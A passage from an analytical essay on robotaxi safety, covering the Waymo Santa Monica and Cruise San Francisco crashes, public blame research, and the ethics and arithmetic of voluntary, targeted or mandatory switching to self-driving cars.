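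Many real drivers would have done much worse than either. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies self-driving cars, argued in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos obey school-zone speed limits, unlike many people, and that a faster car would have hurt the child more. A driver going the legal limit of 25 mph would have hit her before starting to brake, with about 17 times the energy of a 6 mph impact. The Waymo probably did better than a typical driver and a little worse than a careful one.

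The Waymo could also have done better simply by driving slightly slower. A car that can stop from 15 mph when a human can't should be able to pass a school safely at a higher speed than a careful human could, but on this occasion the Waymo was going slightly too fast even with that advantage.

### Where the investigations stand

Both federal investigations appear to be open. NHTSA's covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency is examining whether the Waymo "exercised appropriate caution" given how close it was to the school, the time of day and the children nearby. That question concerns conflict avoidance, so evidence that the car reacted quickly would not answer it. NHTSA is also examining whether Waymo's cars obey speed limits in and around school zones, and what this car did after the impact.

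NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had driven through a school zone and how its software recognises groups of children. It also requested video of the crash starting 30 seconds before contact. The public version of Waymo's reply includes the questions, but the answers are blank. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, has called on Waymo to release the video, which would show what the girl was doing before she appeared and might show whether other children were stepping into the road.

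The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. It intends to issue safety recommendations, and both Waymo and the Santa Monica police are parties to the investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the board's final report on a separate case, in which Waymos passed stopped school buses, to take 12 to 24 months. At the same pace, the Santa Monica report would arrive between January 2027 and January 2028. On 9 November, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned NHTSA's Santa Monica investigation but reported no outcome.

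### The Cruise crash

People can reasonably disagree about whether a careful driver in Santa Monica would have been going slowly enough. The Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involved an error that is much harder to defend.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs a Cruise robotaxi's collision with a pedestrian from two reports that Cruise commissioned. A woman was crossing against the signal at about 9:30 at night. She passed in front of the robotaxi, then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, and later fled. The impact threw her into the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet in front of it. Less than 0.8 seconds later, the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her.

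The robotaxi stopped, but its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped again only because the software detected a problem with the car's movement, and otherwise might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

Koopman lists five errors by Cruise's car or its staff and compares each with what a person might have done:

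| Error | Comparison with a human driver |
|---|---|
| Accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk | The Nissan's driver did the same |
| Did not respond when the Nissan hit her | An inattentive driver might not have either |
| Braked too late to avoid her | An alert driver could not have reacted in time |
| Did not call the emergency services | A driver in shock might also have left this to a passer-by |
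| Drove off with her under the car | No reasonable driver would have done this |

The first four are failures to drive better than an ordinary person, and people might have forgiven them. The fifth is different because almost anyone can correctly say they would have stayed where they were. Even according to Cruise's technical report, an alert and attentive human "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

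A crash rate would not show this difference, because Cruise's crash would count once, just as it would have if the car had stayed still and the woman's injuries had been serious but less severe. A reference model that tests only how a car avoids a collision would not detect it either, because the decisive error came after the impact.

California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and the company stopped driverless operations and recalled 950 vehicles. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left, including the chief executive, and Cruise then cut 24% of its workforce.

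However, much of this was punishment for hiding what had happened. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging when the company briefed regulators and journalists, but its first report to NHTSA left it out, and the video it showed the media ended at impact. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* adds that a state regulator fined the company $112,500 over the alleged cover-up.

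Koopman thinks Cruise's lack of candour, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason it had to stop operating. If so, the case supports the crash-by-crash theory less than it first seems to. Waymo contacted NHTSA on the day of the Santa Monica crash and kept its cars on the road, but the girl's injuries were minor, so the comparison proves little. Nobody knows whether Cruise could have kept operating if it had disclosed the dragging at once.

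### The San Francisco blackout

A robotaxi can fail the comparison with a careful driver without hurting anyone. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and turned off traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars were programmed to treat each dark signal as a four-way stop, but some also sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. The requests came in faster than staff could answer, so cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing while human drivers went around them.

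Slotkin (2026) reports in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that night without a crash or an injury. Waymo still had to suspend its service, and a member of the city's governing board called for a hearing.

Koopman and Widen had warned of this kind of failure in 2024, using the example of a power cut that affects traffic signals. Every car in a fleet may get stuck for the same reason at the same time, whereas human drivers in a blackout make separate mistakes. Fixing this problem can also make cars more likely to move when they should stay still, as Cruise's car did. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged engineers to program it that way.

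### Blame for the same crash

Koopman is predicting how people react, so experiments can test parts of his argument. Researchers usually describe a crash to volunteers, vary whether a person or a machine was driving, and ask how much blame each party deserves.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies of cars in which two drivers share control. In one version, the main driver is on course to avoid a pedestrian, but the second driver takes over and swerves into the pedestrian. The researchers varied whether a human or a machine filled each role. People gave the machines substantial blame, often as much as they gave humans in the same role. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that people blamed the machine less than the human when both made a mistake. These results don't support the idea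 that people judge machines much more harshly than humans for the same mistakes.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* also cites Franklin and colleagues, who found instead that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation they tested. The results may differ because of who else people could blame. Awad and colleagues studied cars with a human on board who shared control, while Franklin and colleagues compared a car driving itself with a person driving. A robotaxi has no human driver to share the blame, so the Franklin result is probably the better guide.

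Franklin and colleagues also found that people blamed both kinds of driver less when the situation was harder. This fits Koopman's view that people consider whether a crash was avoidable, but it suggests they don't condemn every crash equally.

*Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), by De Freitas and colleagues, is the closest test of Koopman's idea. In three experiments with about 5,000 participants in total, the researchers described crashes in which another vehicle was at fault. When the vehicle not at fault was self-driving, people were more likely to think about how it might have avoided the crash or reduced the damage. They also held its maker more liable than they held a human driver in the same position. The Cruise crash was similar, because the Cruise car would not have hit the woman if the Nissan had not hit her first.

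*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a study in which people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash caused by a self-driving car than for one caused by a human driver. An official who expects to share the blame has a reason to react strongly to a single crash, even if the fleet's overall record is good.

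These experiments don't show that people give no credit for avoided crashes. To test that, researchers could tell half of the participants that a company's cars crash 10% less often than human drivers, and the rest that they crash 90% less often. Half of each group would then read about a crash nobody could have avoided, and the other half about one any careful driver would have avoided. If Koopman is right, the type of crash should affect participants' willingness to accept the cars much more than the company's record does.

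Responses since the Santa Monica crash are mixed evidence. Waymo gave a record number of rides in California eight months later, so the crash did not drive passengers away in large numbers. But California later barred Waymo's cars from freeways because they had driven into work zones. There, the regulator was responding to a particular error rather than a crash rate.

### Betrayal aversion

People may also react more strongly when something they bought for protection causes the harm, a tendency called betrayal aversion. In *Betrayal Aversion* (2003), Koehler and Gershoff asked people to choose between two airbags. With the first, a driver in a serious crash had a 2% chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill the driver. Many people preferred the first, even though the second cut the total risk almost in half.

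A simple calculation shows how strong this preference is. If someone counts a death caused by the airbag as *w* times as bad as any other, the first airbag is the better choice only when:

2 < 1 + 0.01*w*, which means *w* > 100

People who chose the first airbag treated a death caused by the airbag as more than 100 times as bad as an ordinary crash death, though some may not have added up the risks.

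If people felt the same way about self-driving cars, a few strange crashes could outweigh a very good record. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths over some distance and self-driving cars cause 20, two of which seem like betrayals. If those two each counted 100 times as much as an ordinary death, the 20 deaths would feel like 218. But even with this weighting, people would not reject the cars in Koopman's thought experiment, because 40 horrific deaths would count as 4,000, still far fewer than 40,000.

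Betrayal aversion probably applies best to people who buy or ride in a self-driving car because it is supposed to be safer. It applies less well to the girl in Santa Monica or the woman in San Francisco, who had not chosen to rely on the car for safety. It may also be weaker among passengers who see a robotaxi mainly as a convenient taxi. Researchers could test this by describing the same crash to two groups and telling only one that the company had advertised the car as a way to save lives.

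### Slotkin's reply

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon and an executive at the American health system Geisinger, argues that people demand near-perfection from self-driving cars because they compare them with an idealised version of themselves. In his view, this delays a technology that would prevent deaths. About 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers, and most of those deaths attract far less attention than the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco did.

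The comparison with the blackout is vivid but uneven, because it sets one company's bad night against a whole country's driving. Deaths are so rare per mile that a single night without any gives almost no evidence about whether Waymo is safer. Waymo's much lower rate of serious injuries better supports Slotkin's argument.

Delaying self-driving cars could still lead to many deaths. If the cars drove a tenth of American miles and halved the death rate on those miles, about 1,800 fewer people would die each year, so a five-year delay would mean about 9,000 more deaths. This assumes that the cars replace driving of average risk and that public resistance causes the delay. High costs, limited service areas and software that can't yet handle snow would slow adoption even if nobody objected.

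Slotkin's explanation of the resistance is less certain. Teaching people about the better-than-average effect did not noticeably lower the level of safety they demanded from self-driving cars, and non-drivers often set high standards too. Overrating their own driving may explain why readers feel sure they would have avoided a particular crash, but it does not seem to explain most of the demand for very safe cars.

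Koopman and Slotkin disagree less than they seem to, because Koopman is mainly predicting how people will react and Slotkin is arguing about how they should. Koopman could be right about the reaction even if Slotkin is right that it leads to more deaths, so a company that wants to save lives has to plan for it. Koopman recommends being open about failures and accepting responsibility instead of repeating that the cars are safer than people.

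A robotaxi's crash also deserves closer examination than a person's because every car with the same software may make the same mistake in the same situation. One crash can therefore expose a danger across thousands of vehicles, whereas a human driver's mistake reveals little about other drivers. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles after one of them dragged a pedestrian.

The same feature should make errors easier to correct. Riggs told KQED that companies can update a whole fleet, so it should not make the same mistake twice. Waymo's record with school buses shows that updates don't always prevent repeated mistakes. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo updated its software, but according to Claims Journal, most of the violations NHTSA is now reviewing happened after the company said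 the update was complete. In November 2026 the agency opened an investigation into 2,895 vehicles to find out why. Riggs says some of the incidents were more complicated than they looked and not entirely Waymo's fault.

Medicine offers a way to take both arguments seriously. A surgeon whose patients die half as often as average is still liable for leaving a sponge inside one of them, but the hospital would not normally close the operating theatre over it. Similarly, a robotaxi crash could be judged against a careful driver's conduct to decide who pays and what the company must fix, while the fleet's overall record could carry more weight in deciding whether it stays on the road. A single crash would justify taking the cars off the road if it revealed a dangerous fault that the company could not quickly correct, or if the company lied about the crash.

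## What changes when switching is voluntary, targeted or compulsory

A fleet of self-driving cars can raise or lower the number of crashes, depending on whose driving it replaces. In the invented example used earlier, people drive attentively on 90% of miles, with 1 crash per million miles, and impaired on the other 10%, with 11. The average is 2, and the self-driving car has 1.5. The table shows the crash rate of all traffic if different groups hand over their driving:

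| Who switches | Calculation | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 | 2.00 |
| Only attentive drivers | 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 11 | 2.45 |
| Everybody | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| Only impaired drivers | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 | 1.05 |

Although the car is 25% safer than the average driver, crashes rise by more than a fifth if only attentive drivers switch to it. They fall by almost half if only impaired drivers switch, even though nine-tenths of the driving stays the same.

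Targeted switching means moving only high-risk drivers or high-risk trips to automated driving. A universal mandate is a law that ends human driving on ordinary public roads. In the example, perfect targeting beats a mandate because a mandate also puts attentive drivers into a car that crashes more than they do. Let *c* be the car's crash rate and *p* the share of miles that people drive impaired. A mandate gives an average of *c*, and perfect targeting gives (1 − *p*) + *pc*. The mandate is better when:

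*c* < (1 − *p*) + *pc*, which simplifies to *c* < 1

Forcing everyone to switch beats perfectly targeting impaired drivers only if the car is safer than an attentive driver, no matter how common impaired driving is.

Voluntary switching can increase or reduce crashes. If a share *a* of attentive miles and a share *b* of impaired miles switch, the average becomes 2 + 0.45*a* − 0.95*b*. Crashes fall only if *b* is more than about 47% of *a*, so if half of the attentive miles switch, at least 24% of the impaired miles must switch too. Robotaxis waiting outside bars would help reduce crashes, but sales to cautious commuters who never drink before driving would not.

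### Limits of the example

No government can target perfectly, since most drunk drivers get home without meeting the police. The worse the targeting, the better a mandate looks by comparison:

| Car's crash rate | Share of impaired miles that targeting must replace to match a mandate |
|---|---|
| 1.8 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 53% |
| 1.2 | 82% |
| 1.0 | 100% |

A mandate could therefore beat realistic targeting even with a car that is somewhat worse than an attentive driver.

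The example also overstates how many ordinary crashes targeting could prevent. In Goodall's figures, unimpaired driving leads to only 3% fewer crashes of all kinds than average driving. Most of that difference comes from distraction, and a law aimed at distracted drivers would have to cover nearly everybody. Targeting works better against deaths, since drunk drivers are a fifth of the drivers in fatal crashes.

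Real self-driving cars may also be much safer than the one in the example. By the earlier estimate, Waymo has roughly half as many police-reportable crashes as attentive drivers, which would make *c* about 0.5. A mandate would then cut the average from 2 to 0.5, and perfect targeting would cut it to 0.95. But 70% of the mandate's benefit would come from replacing the impaired tenth of driving, and the law would have to compel everyone else to switch to get the remaining 30%.

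Self-driving cars might become even safer once no human drivers remained, because they could coordinate with one another. If the car's rate fell from 1.5 in mixed traffic to 0.9 in fully automated traffic, a mandate would lead to a lower overall rate than targeting (0.9 against 1.05), even though the same car was worse than an attentive driver in mixed traffic. No city has had fully automated traffic, so the size of this effect is a guess.

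A single crash rate doesn't show who gets hurt. Suppose that over the same distance, an attentive driver's car injures six of its occupants and four people outside it, while a self-driving car injures eight occupants and two people outside. Both cars injure ten people, but a pedestrian should want the driver to switch even though the driver should refuse. Whether victims are inside or outside the vehicle also matters for drunk driving, because only 27% of the people killed in drunk-driving crashes in 2024 were outside the drunk driver's vehicle.

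### Releasing the cars early

The RAND estimate that early release could save some 500,000 lives rests on assumptions about switching. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the model behind the estimate. The user enters how much people will travel, how the safety of human-driven cars will change, when self-driving cars will arrive and how quickly they will spread. The user also enters how safe self-driving cars are at first and later, whether they make people travel more, and whether older ones can receive upgrades. The model then calculates deaths in each year with and without self-driving cars.

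RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 scenarios that the researchers ran:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario the cars improve until they are about 90% safer than human drivers in 2035. That improvement matters far more than the first 10%. At the 2025 death toll, cars that were 10% safer than average and did 1% of all driving would save about 37 lives a year, while cars that were 90% safer and did 80% of the driving would save about 26,000. Early release brings the larger saving sooner, which is why it saved more lives in the long run in every scenario. It also saved more in the near term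 in most of them.

But the model does not predict how many people will switch. In October 2025 Gallup found that 19% of Americans would own or lease a driverless car, no more than in 2018. Robotaxis could spread without people buying driverless cars, but driverless cars are still far from driving 80% of all miles. Kalra also accepted that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would, and thought the right moment for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

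The inputs also don't include which drivers switch first. In the invented example, a car 10% safer than average would have 1.8 crashes per million miles, so an attentive driver who switched to it would crash 80% more often. If most early buyers were attentive, early release would increase deaths until the cars improved.

RAND argued that the cars needed wide use to improve quickly, because small test fleets gather experience slowly. Waymo has since reported 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers with a fleet of a few thousand vehicles, which does less than 0.01% of American driving. A company can evidently make its cars far more than 10% safer than average human drivers before a mass release. This weakens the case for selling barely better cars, but it also makes it harder for a company that already has much safer ones to justify further delay. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband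 was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the research.

### The moral case for a mandate

Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, philosophers at Monash University in Australia, argued in 2017 that human driving should become illegal once self-driving cars endanger other people less than human drivers do. People have a strong claim to risk their own lives but a much weaker one to risk the lives of others. The public supports laws against drunk driving because drunk drivers add danger that transport does not require. Sparrow and Howard reason that once a safer machine can make the same trip, a sober driver also adds needless danger and becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot".

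Sparrow and Howard mainly compare self-driving cars with human drivers in general, but they accept that a car could beat the average and still be more dangerous than most drivers. Someone who wants to minimise total deaths would introduce the cars as soon as they beat the average, while someone who objects to trading one person's safety for another's might wait until they beat most drivers, or even the best. Sparrow and Howard lean towards the first view for public health. They expect the difference to matter only briefly, because engineers who can build a car that beats the average driver will soon build one that beats the best. Waymo's record partly supports that forecast, since its cars probably beat attentive drivers but may not beat the best ones.

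The average driver is easier to defend as the benchmark for allowing self-driving cars than for requiring people to use them. In the invented example, a car with 1.5 crashes per million miles is safer than the average driver, yet someone who cared only about total crashes would still prefer well-targeted switching to a mandate. A mandate would be justified only if the car were safer than attentive drivers or there were evidence that targeting had failed.

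Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to speed up changes in the law. Someone injured by a human driver could argue that the driver was negligent to take the wheel when the car could have driven itself. Another victim might sue the manufacturer for providing a steering wheel at all. Because people keep their cars for about a decade or longer, Sparrow and Howard think governments would probably start by requiring new cars to have no manual controls, or by banning manual driving in cars that can drive themselves.

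Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, assume a future in which self-driving cars are "significantly safer" than manually driven ones. They use a thought experiment about a hand grenade to argue that the risk from ordinary driving is not negligible and that people do not accept such risks without some compensation. Human drivers can currently defend the risk they impose because cars give nearly everybody, including pedestrians, more mobility. That defence weakens if machines can provide the same mobility with fewer deaths. They would ban manual cars from regular traffic but propose a way to accommodate people who love driving.

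They compare self-driving cars with manual driving as a whole, so whether a ban would benefit an attentive driver depends largely on how much safer "significantly" means. In the invented example, that driver would gain from a ban only if the car were more than 50% safer than average.

### The right to drive

The philosopher William Ratoff argued in 2022 that requiring people to switch to self-driving cars would be wrong even if the cars were safer. He begins with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others. Ratoff takes "harm" to mean a violation of somebody's rights. He argues that a person who chooses to drive violates nobody's rights, so the state may not forbid human driving.

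Sparrow and Howard would reply that other people have a right not to face unnecessary risks. Ratoff accepts only a right against *significant* unnecessary risks. A jogger on the pavement might knock over a stranger, and could have used a treadmill at home, but few people would say the jogger had violated the stranger's rights.

Ratoff then compares two drivers. Let *X* be the risk that a human driver imposes on others over a given distance, and *Y* the smaller risk that a self-driving car would impose. Someone who goes for a drive purely for fun, when they could have watched television, adds a risk of *X*. Someone who drives to work instead of taking a self-driving car adds only *X* − *Y*. He concludes that if the drive for fun is permissible, so is the drive to work.

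The comparison is sound, but the argument depends on driving for pleasure remaining permissible. People may tolerate it partly because there has never been another way to enjoy a drive, and because the police cannot check why someone is on the road. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* points out that most philosophers would rather reject a theory of risk that forbade driving than reconsider whether driving is acceptable. They formed that view when cars had no safer alternative.

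Ratoff also relies on how rarely a trip kills anyone. He puts the American rate at one death per 1.08 million miles, but his own totals, 32,675 deaths in 3,026 billion miles, give one per 93 million. The corrected rate helps his case, but a low risk per trip does little to show that the law should allow the trip. Even if a drunk driver were 11 times as deadly as the average driver, a five-mile drive home would kill somebody only about once in 1.7 million trips, yet nearly everyone thinks the law should forbid that drive.

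Ratoff answers that drunk driving adds far more risk than choosing to drive sober does. This holds in the invented example, where being drunk adds 10 crashes per million miles to an attentive driver's rate, and driving attentively instead of using a perfect machine adds at most 1. A law could set a limit between these two amounts. But Ratoff does not say how much risk is significant, so he cannot show that the limit should stay the same when safer cars arrive.

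Ratoff's argument is about responsible, sober drivers. It gives drunk drivers no right to drive, so it is compatible with targeted switching. He also allows that people may have a moral duty to switch, even if the state should not enforce it.

### Weighing the costs of a ban

In *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?* (Verdict, 2016), the legal scholar Michael Dorf considered what people would lose if self-driving cars were compulsory. Some enjoy driving, and some would want to keep an old car out of nostalgia. Others would feel anxious in a self-driving car however safe it was. A few exceptionally good drivers might be safer driving themselves, although Dorf expects their number to fall to zero as the technology improves.

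Dorf takes the anxiety most seriously. The law lets people who are afraid of flying travel by road, which is more dangerous, because forcing them onto a plane would do them real harm. The example is stronger than it looks because a nervous flyer who drives across the country also endangers other people.

Dorf thinks saving tens of thousands of lives a year clearly outweighs these losses. But American law does not always follow a simple weighing of benefits against losses. It lets people skydive, and it requires cars to be safe enough without requiring everybody to buy the safest model. Dorf replies that "safe enough" changes with technology. Few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, and nobody would now defend selling one without them. Many of the benefits of self-driving cars would also go to people in other vehicles, so the freedom to refuse one is harder to defend than the freedom to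 ride without a helmet. Dorf favours an eventual ban.

He asks about a car that is ten times less likely than a human-driven car to have a serious crash, then about one that is a hundred or a thousand times less likely. In the invented example, a car ten times safer than average would have 0.2 crashes per million miles, a fifth of the attentive driver's rate. So although he compares the car with the average, it would also be safer than attentive drivers.

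### The careful driver's complaint

If self-driving cars were less safe than attentive drivers, a mandate would force those drivers to accept more risk. In the invented example, they would crash 50% more often so that other people could crash less. Speed limits also restrict good drivers for everyone's sake, but they slow those drivers down without putting them in more danger.

A supporter of the mandate could answer that hardly anyone can prove they are such a driver, since a clean record is weak evidence. This is a good reply to someone who merely feels careful, but it is less convincing when a person's car has recorded years of sober, attentive driving.

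A mandate would also mean the careful driver met fewer drunk drivers, which might reduce their risk by more than switching raised it. But targeted switching would take the same drunk drivers off the road and let the careful driver keep the lower risk of driving themselves.

Legislators could exempt drivers who pass a harder test and agree to monitoring of their speed, phone use and alcohol. Exemptions would be expensive to police, and people with money and time would find them easier to get. It would be simpler to delay a mandate until the cars clearly beat attentive drivers on the roads the law covers. Waymo may already do so in Phoenix, but its record there doesn't justify compelling a farmer in Minnesota to use a self-driving car in the snow.

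### Chosen and imposed risks

Even a safer car might not satisfy people who had no choice about using it. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of activities with their benefits. He concluded that the public accepts roughly a thousand times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with similar benefits, such as living with electric power.

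Starr inferred what risks people accept from what society already tolerated, which assumes that people knew the risks and had some say in them. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly and found that many considered existing risks too high. Imposed risks also tend to be ones that people dread, understand poorly or cannot control, so choice alone may explain only part of the gap Starr found. His factor of a thousand is not a sensible target for self-driving cars, but it is plausible that people want more safety when a risk is imposed on them.

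Choice also matters in practice because people who hate being driven by a machine won't switch voluntarily, and a company can sell to others. A mandate includes them, so the car has to be safe enough to make up for what they lose.

Voluntary and compulsory switching also differ ethically. Dakota Digital Academy's *A duty to use autonomous vehicles* says that society should respect a person's informed decision to take a risk, but that it is generally wrong to impose a hazard on others without their knowledge or consent. This principle counts against a mandate, which imposes the machine's risk on the driver, but also in favor of one, because human drivers impose a risk on pedestrians who never agreed to it. The conflict disappears if the car is safer for both, but if it makes pedestrians safer and the driver less safe, one or the other has to bear a risk they did not choose.

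### Switching drunk drivers first

Courts already take licences from dangerous drivers, but often reluctantly. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* opposes a ban on human driving but points out that some judges let repeat drunk drivers keep their licences because those drivers have no other way to get to work or care for their children. Robotaxis would remove that reason for leniency. The same reasoning applies to old people who can no longer drive safely but would be stranded without a car.

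Taking away a licence also replaces the person's sober driving. Someone who is drunk on a share *q* of their miles, and attentive on the rest, has an average of 1 + 10*q* crashes per million miles. Moving all of their driving to the car with 1.5 reduces crashes if *q* is above 5%. For somebody who is drunk on a fifth of their miles, the options compare like this:

| Policy | Crashes per million miles |
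|---|---|
| Keeps driving as before | 3.0 |
| Loses licence and always uses the self-driving car | 1.5 |
| Drives when sober and uses the self-driving car when drunk | 1.1 |

An ignition interlock, which stops a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test, comes close to the last policy if a robotaxi is available. Interlocks don't prevent people from driving while tired or using a phone, and an offender may borrow a car without one.

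California has considered several laws of this kind. Streetsblog SF's *Petrie-Norris, Archuleta Introduce Legislation Mandating Breathalyzer for All DUI Offenders* (2025) describes AB 366, a bill that would require an interlock for anyone convicted of drunk driving, when the law at the time required one only after multiple convictions. A package of proposals in February 2026 again included interlocks for first-time offenders and would also start a licence suspension when an offender leaves custody, according to the Office of Assemblymember Cottie Petrie-Norris (2026). Under the existing rules, a three-year revocation for vehicular manslaughter often starts while the driver is in prison, so the driver might be eligible for a licence again on release. Another bill, AB 1546, would revoke licences for five years after four drunk-driving convictions within a decade, according to the same office.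 None of these measures requires anyone to use a self-driving car, but robotaxis would make it easier for offenders to cope with all of them.

All of them apply after a conviction, so they miss drivers the police have never caught. If convicted drivers accounted for a fifth of impaired miles, moving all of that fifth to the self-driving car would lower the average in the example only from 2 to 1.81.

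Targeting drunk drivers also requires cars that don't need a sober person ready to take over, and a law that lets drunk people ride in them. According to the California Senate Public Safety Committee, a bill called AB 2502 would define "drive" in drunk-driving law to include moving a car with automation up to Level 3, at which a person must still be ready to take over, but not cars that need no such person. The committee's analysis mentions a Tesla driver who passed out on the San Francisco Bay Bridge in 2018 at more than twice the legal alcohol limit, then argued that the car's automation meant he had not been driving drunk.

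### Insurance prices

Insurance could encourage dangerous drivers to switch without banning anybody. The technologist Brad Templeton, in *Would we ever ban human driving?* (2014), put the average American premium at about 6 cents a mile and guessed that a safe self-driving car might cost 1 cent a mile to insure. He did not expect premiums for human drivers to rise, because their crashes would not become more common or more costly. A trip might cost $6 for a passenger and $8 for somebody who drove, and many people would decide that driving was not worth the extra $2.

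Whether premiums rise depends on who keeps driving. Suppose insurers in the invented example charge every human driver the same rate per mile. If half of the attentive miles switch, the average risk of the remaining human driving rises from 2 to 2.8, and the premium should rise by about 41%. If half of the impaired miles switch, the average falls to 1.5 and the premium should drop by 24%. Templeton expected the second outcome because he hoped that drunk drivers would be the first to switch.

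Prices that matched each person's risk would work better. If 6 cents covers a risk of 2, the attentive driver should pay 3 cents, the impaired driver 33 cents and the owner of the self-driving car 4.5 cents. The attentive driver would then save money by continuing to drive, and the impaired driver would save a great deal by switching. Those choices would minimise crashes. But an insurer sets the price before it knows who will drive drunk. Devices that record speed, braking and phone use can bring prices closer to each person's risk, but they reduce privacy.

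### Roads without human drivers

A city could also ban human driving only in certain places. Templeton describes intersections without traffic lights, where self-driving cars would pass through gaps in each other's paths, and lanes that could safely change direction without barriers. Both would require every car there to be self-driving. He doubts that such benefits would overcome objections from people who want to drive, and notes that governments usually let old technology die out rather than ban it. For example, people may still drive antique cars, although these are far more dangerous than modern ones.

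Partial bans can be limited to the places where the evidence for self-driving cars is strongest, an advantage Templeton does not mention. Waymo's record is strongest on slow city streets, where a bus or robotaxi is also easiest to find. A careful driver banned from a few central streets would give up much less than one banned from driving altogether. The city would still need a plan for failures. During the San Francisco blackout, human drivers could at least go around the stalled Waymos, but if every car on the street had been waiting for a remote worker, nobody could have moved.

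### Making human drivers safer

Driver assistance, such as automatic braking, makes human driving safer and so reduces a self-driving car's relative advantage. In the invented example, if better technology halved the crash rate of impaired driving to 5.5, the average rate would fall from 2 to 1.45. The self-driving car, with a rate of 1.5, would go from 25% safer than average to slightly more dangerous than average. Something similar may already be happening, since drivers of newer cars make fewer insurance claims than drivers in general.

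Mandatory self-driving cars therefore have to be safer than human drivers could be with help, as well as safer than they are now. Zipper argues that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes than waiting for robotaxis. *Regulation and the Risk of Inaction*, a chapter in a book on automated driving, recommends bringing the law and drivers' behaviour closer to what is reasonable. It also suggests that a higher fuel tax would encourage automation if automated cars turn out to use less fuel.

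Governments have been slow to require even modest aids such as speed limiters, which would save many lives but which most drivers do without. Sparrow and Howard considered this objection to compulsory switching and replied that a speed limiter takes something away from drivers, while a self-driving car gives them free time. That explains why many people might welcome the car, but not why somebody who resents a speed limiter would accept losing the steering wheel.

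### Proposals and polls

Recent political proposals would mostly restrict self-driving cars. Timar-Wilcox (2026), in *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars*, reported that in September 2026 the city was considering an ordinance that would require a human driver in every driverless car. Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, describes these drivers as "safety monitors" who would earn at least the minimum wage. The Argument reports that Massachusetts and Washington state have considered similar requirements. Calls to end human driving come mainly from individual writers. Donnelly (2025), a property developer in Toronto, says in the blog post *The public health case for eliminating human drivers* that Waymo's safety record already suggests nobody should be driving.

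Polls are consistent with this. In September 2025 The Argument asked Americans whether their city or town should allow or ban self-driving cars, and 28% chose to allow them while 41% chose a ban. Polls about banning *human* driving are rarer and older. In a 2016 Kelley Blue Book poll, reported by Hawkins, 80% said that people should always have the option to drive themselves. But when the same respondents were asked about a trade-off, 49% preferred safer roads with less control and 51% preferred to keep control. The 80% figure may therefore overstate opposition to a mandate, although the technology was hypothetical for nearly everyone at the time.

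YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey of 1,112 American adults in May, helps explain why public acceptance of a mandate would be hard to win. Asked which was currently safer to ride in, 72% chose a car they drove themselves and 8% chose a driverless one. When the choice was between a car driven by an average person and a driverless car, 65% chose the human driver and 7% the driverless car. Respondents' overconfidence in their own driving can explain little of this second preference, because the question did not involve their driving. Most people do not yet accept that driverless cars drive more safely than even the average person.

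The same survey found little difference between chosen and unchosen risks. About 29% of respondents said they would feel safe as a passenger in a driverless car, and 27% as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars. These answers measure how dangerous people think the cars are, so they cannot show whether people would demand a larger safety margin from a car they had to use.

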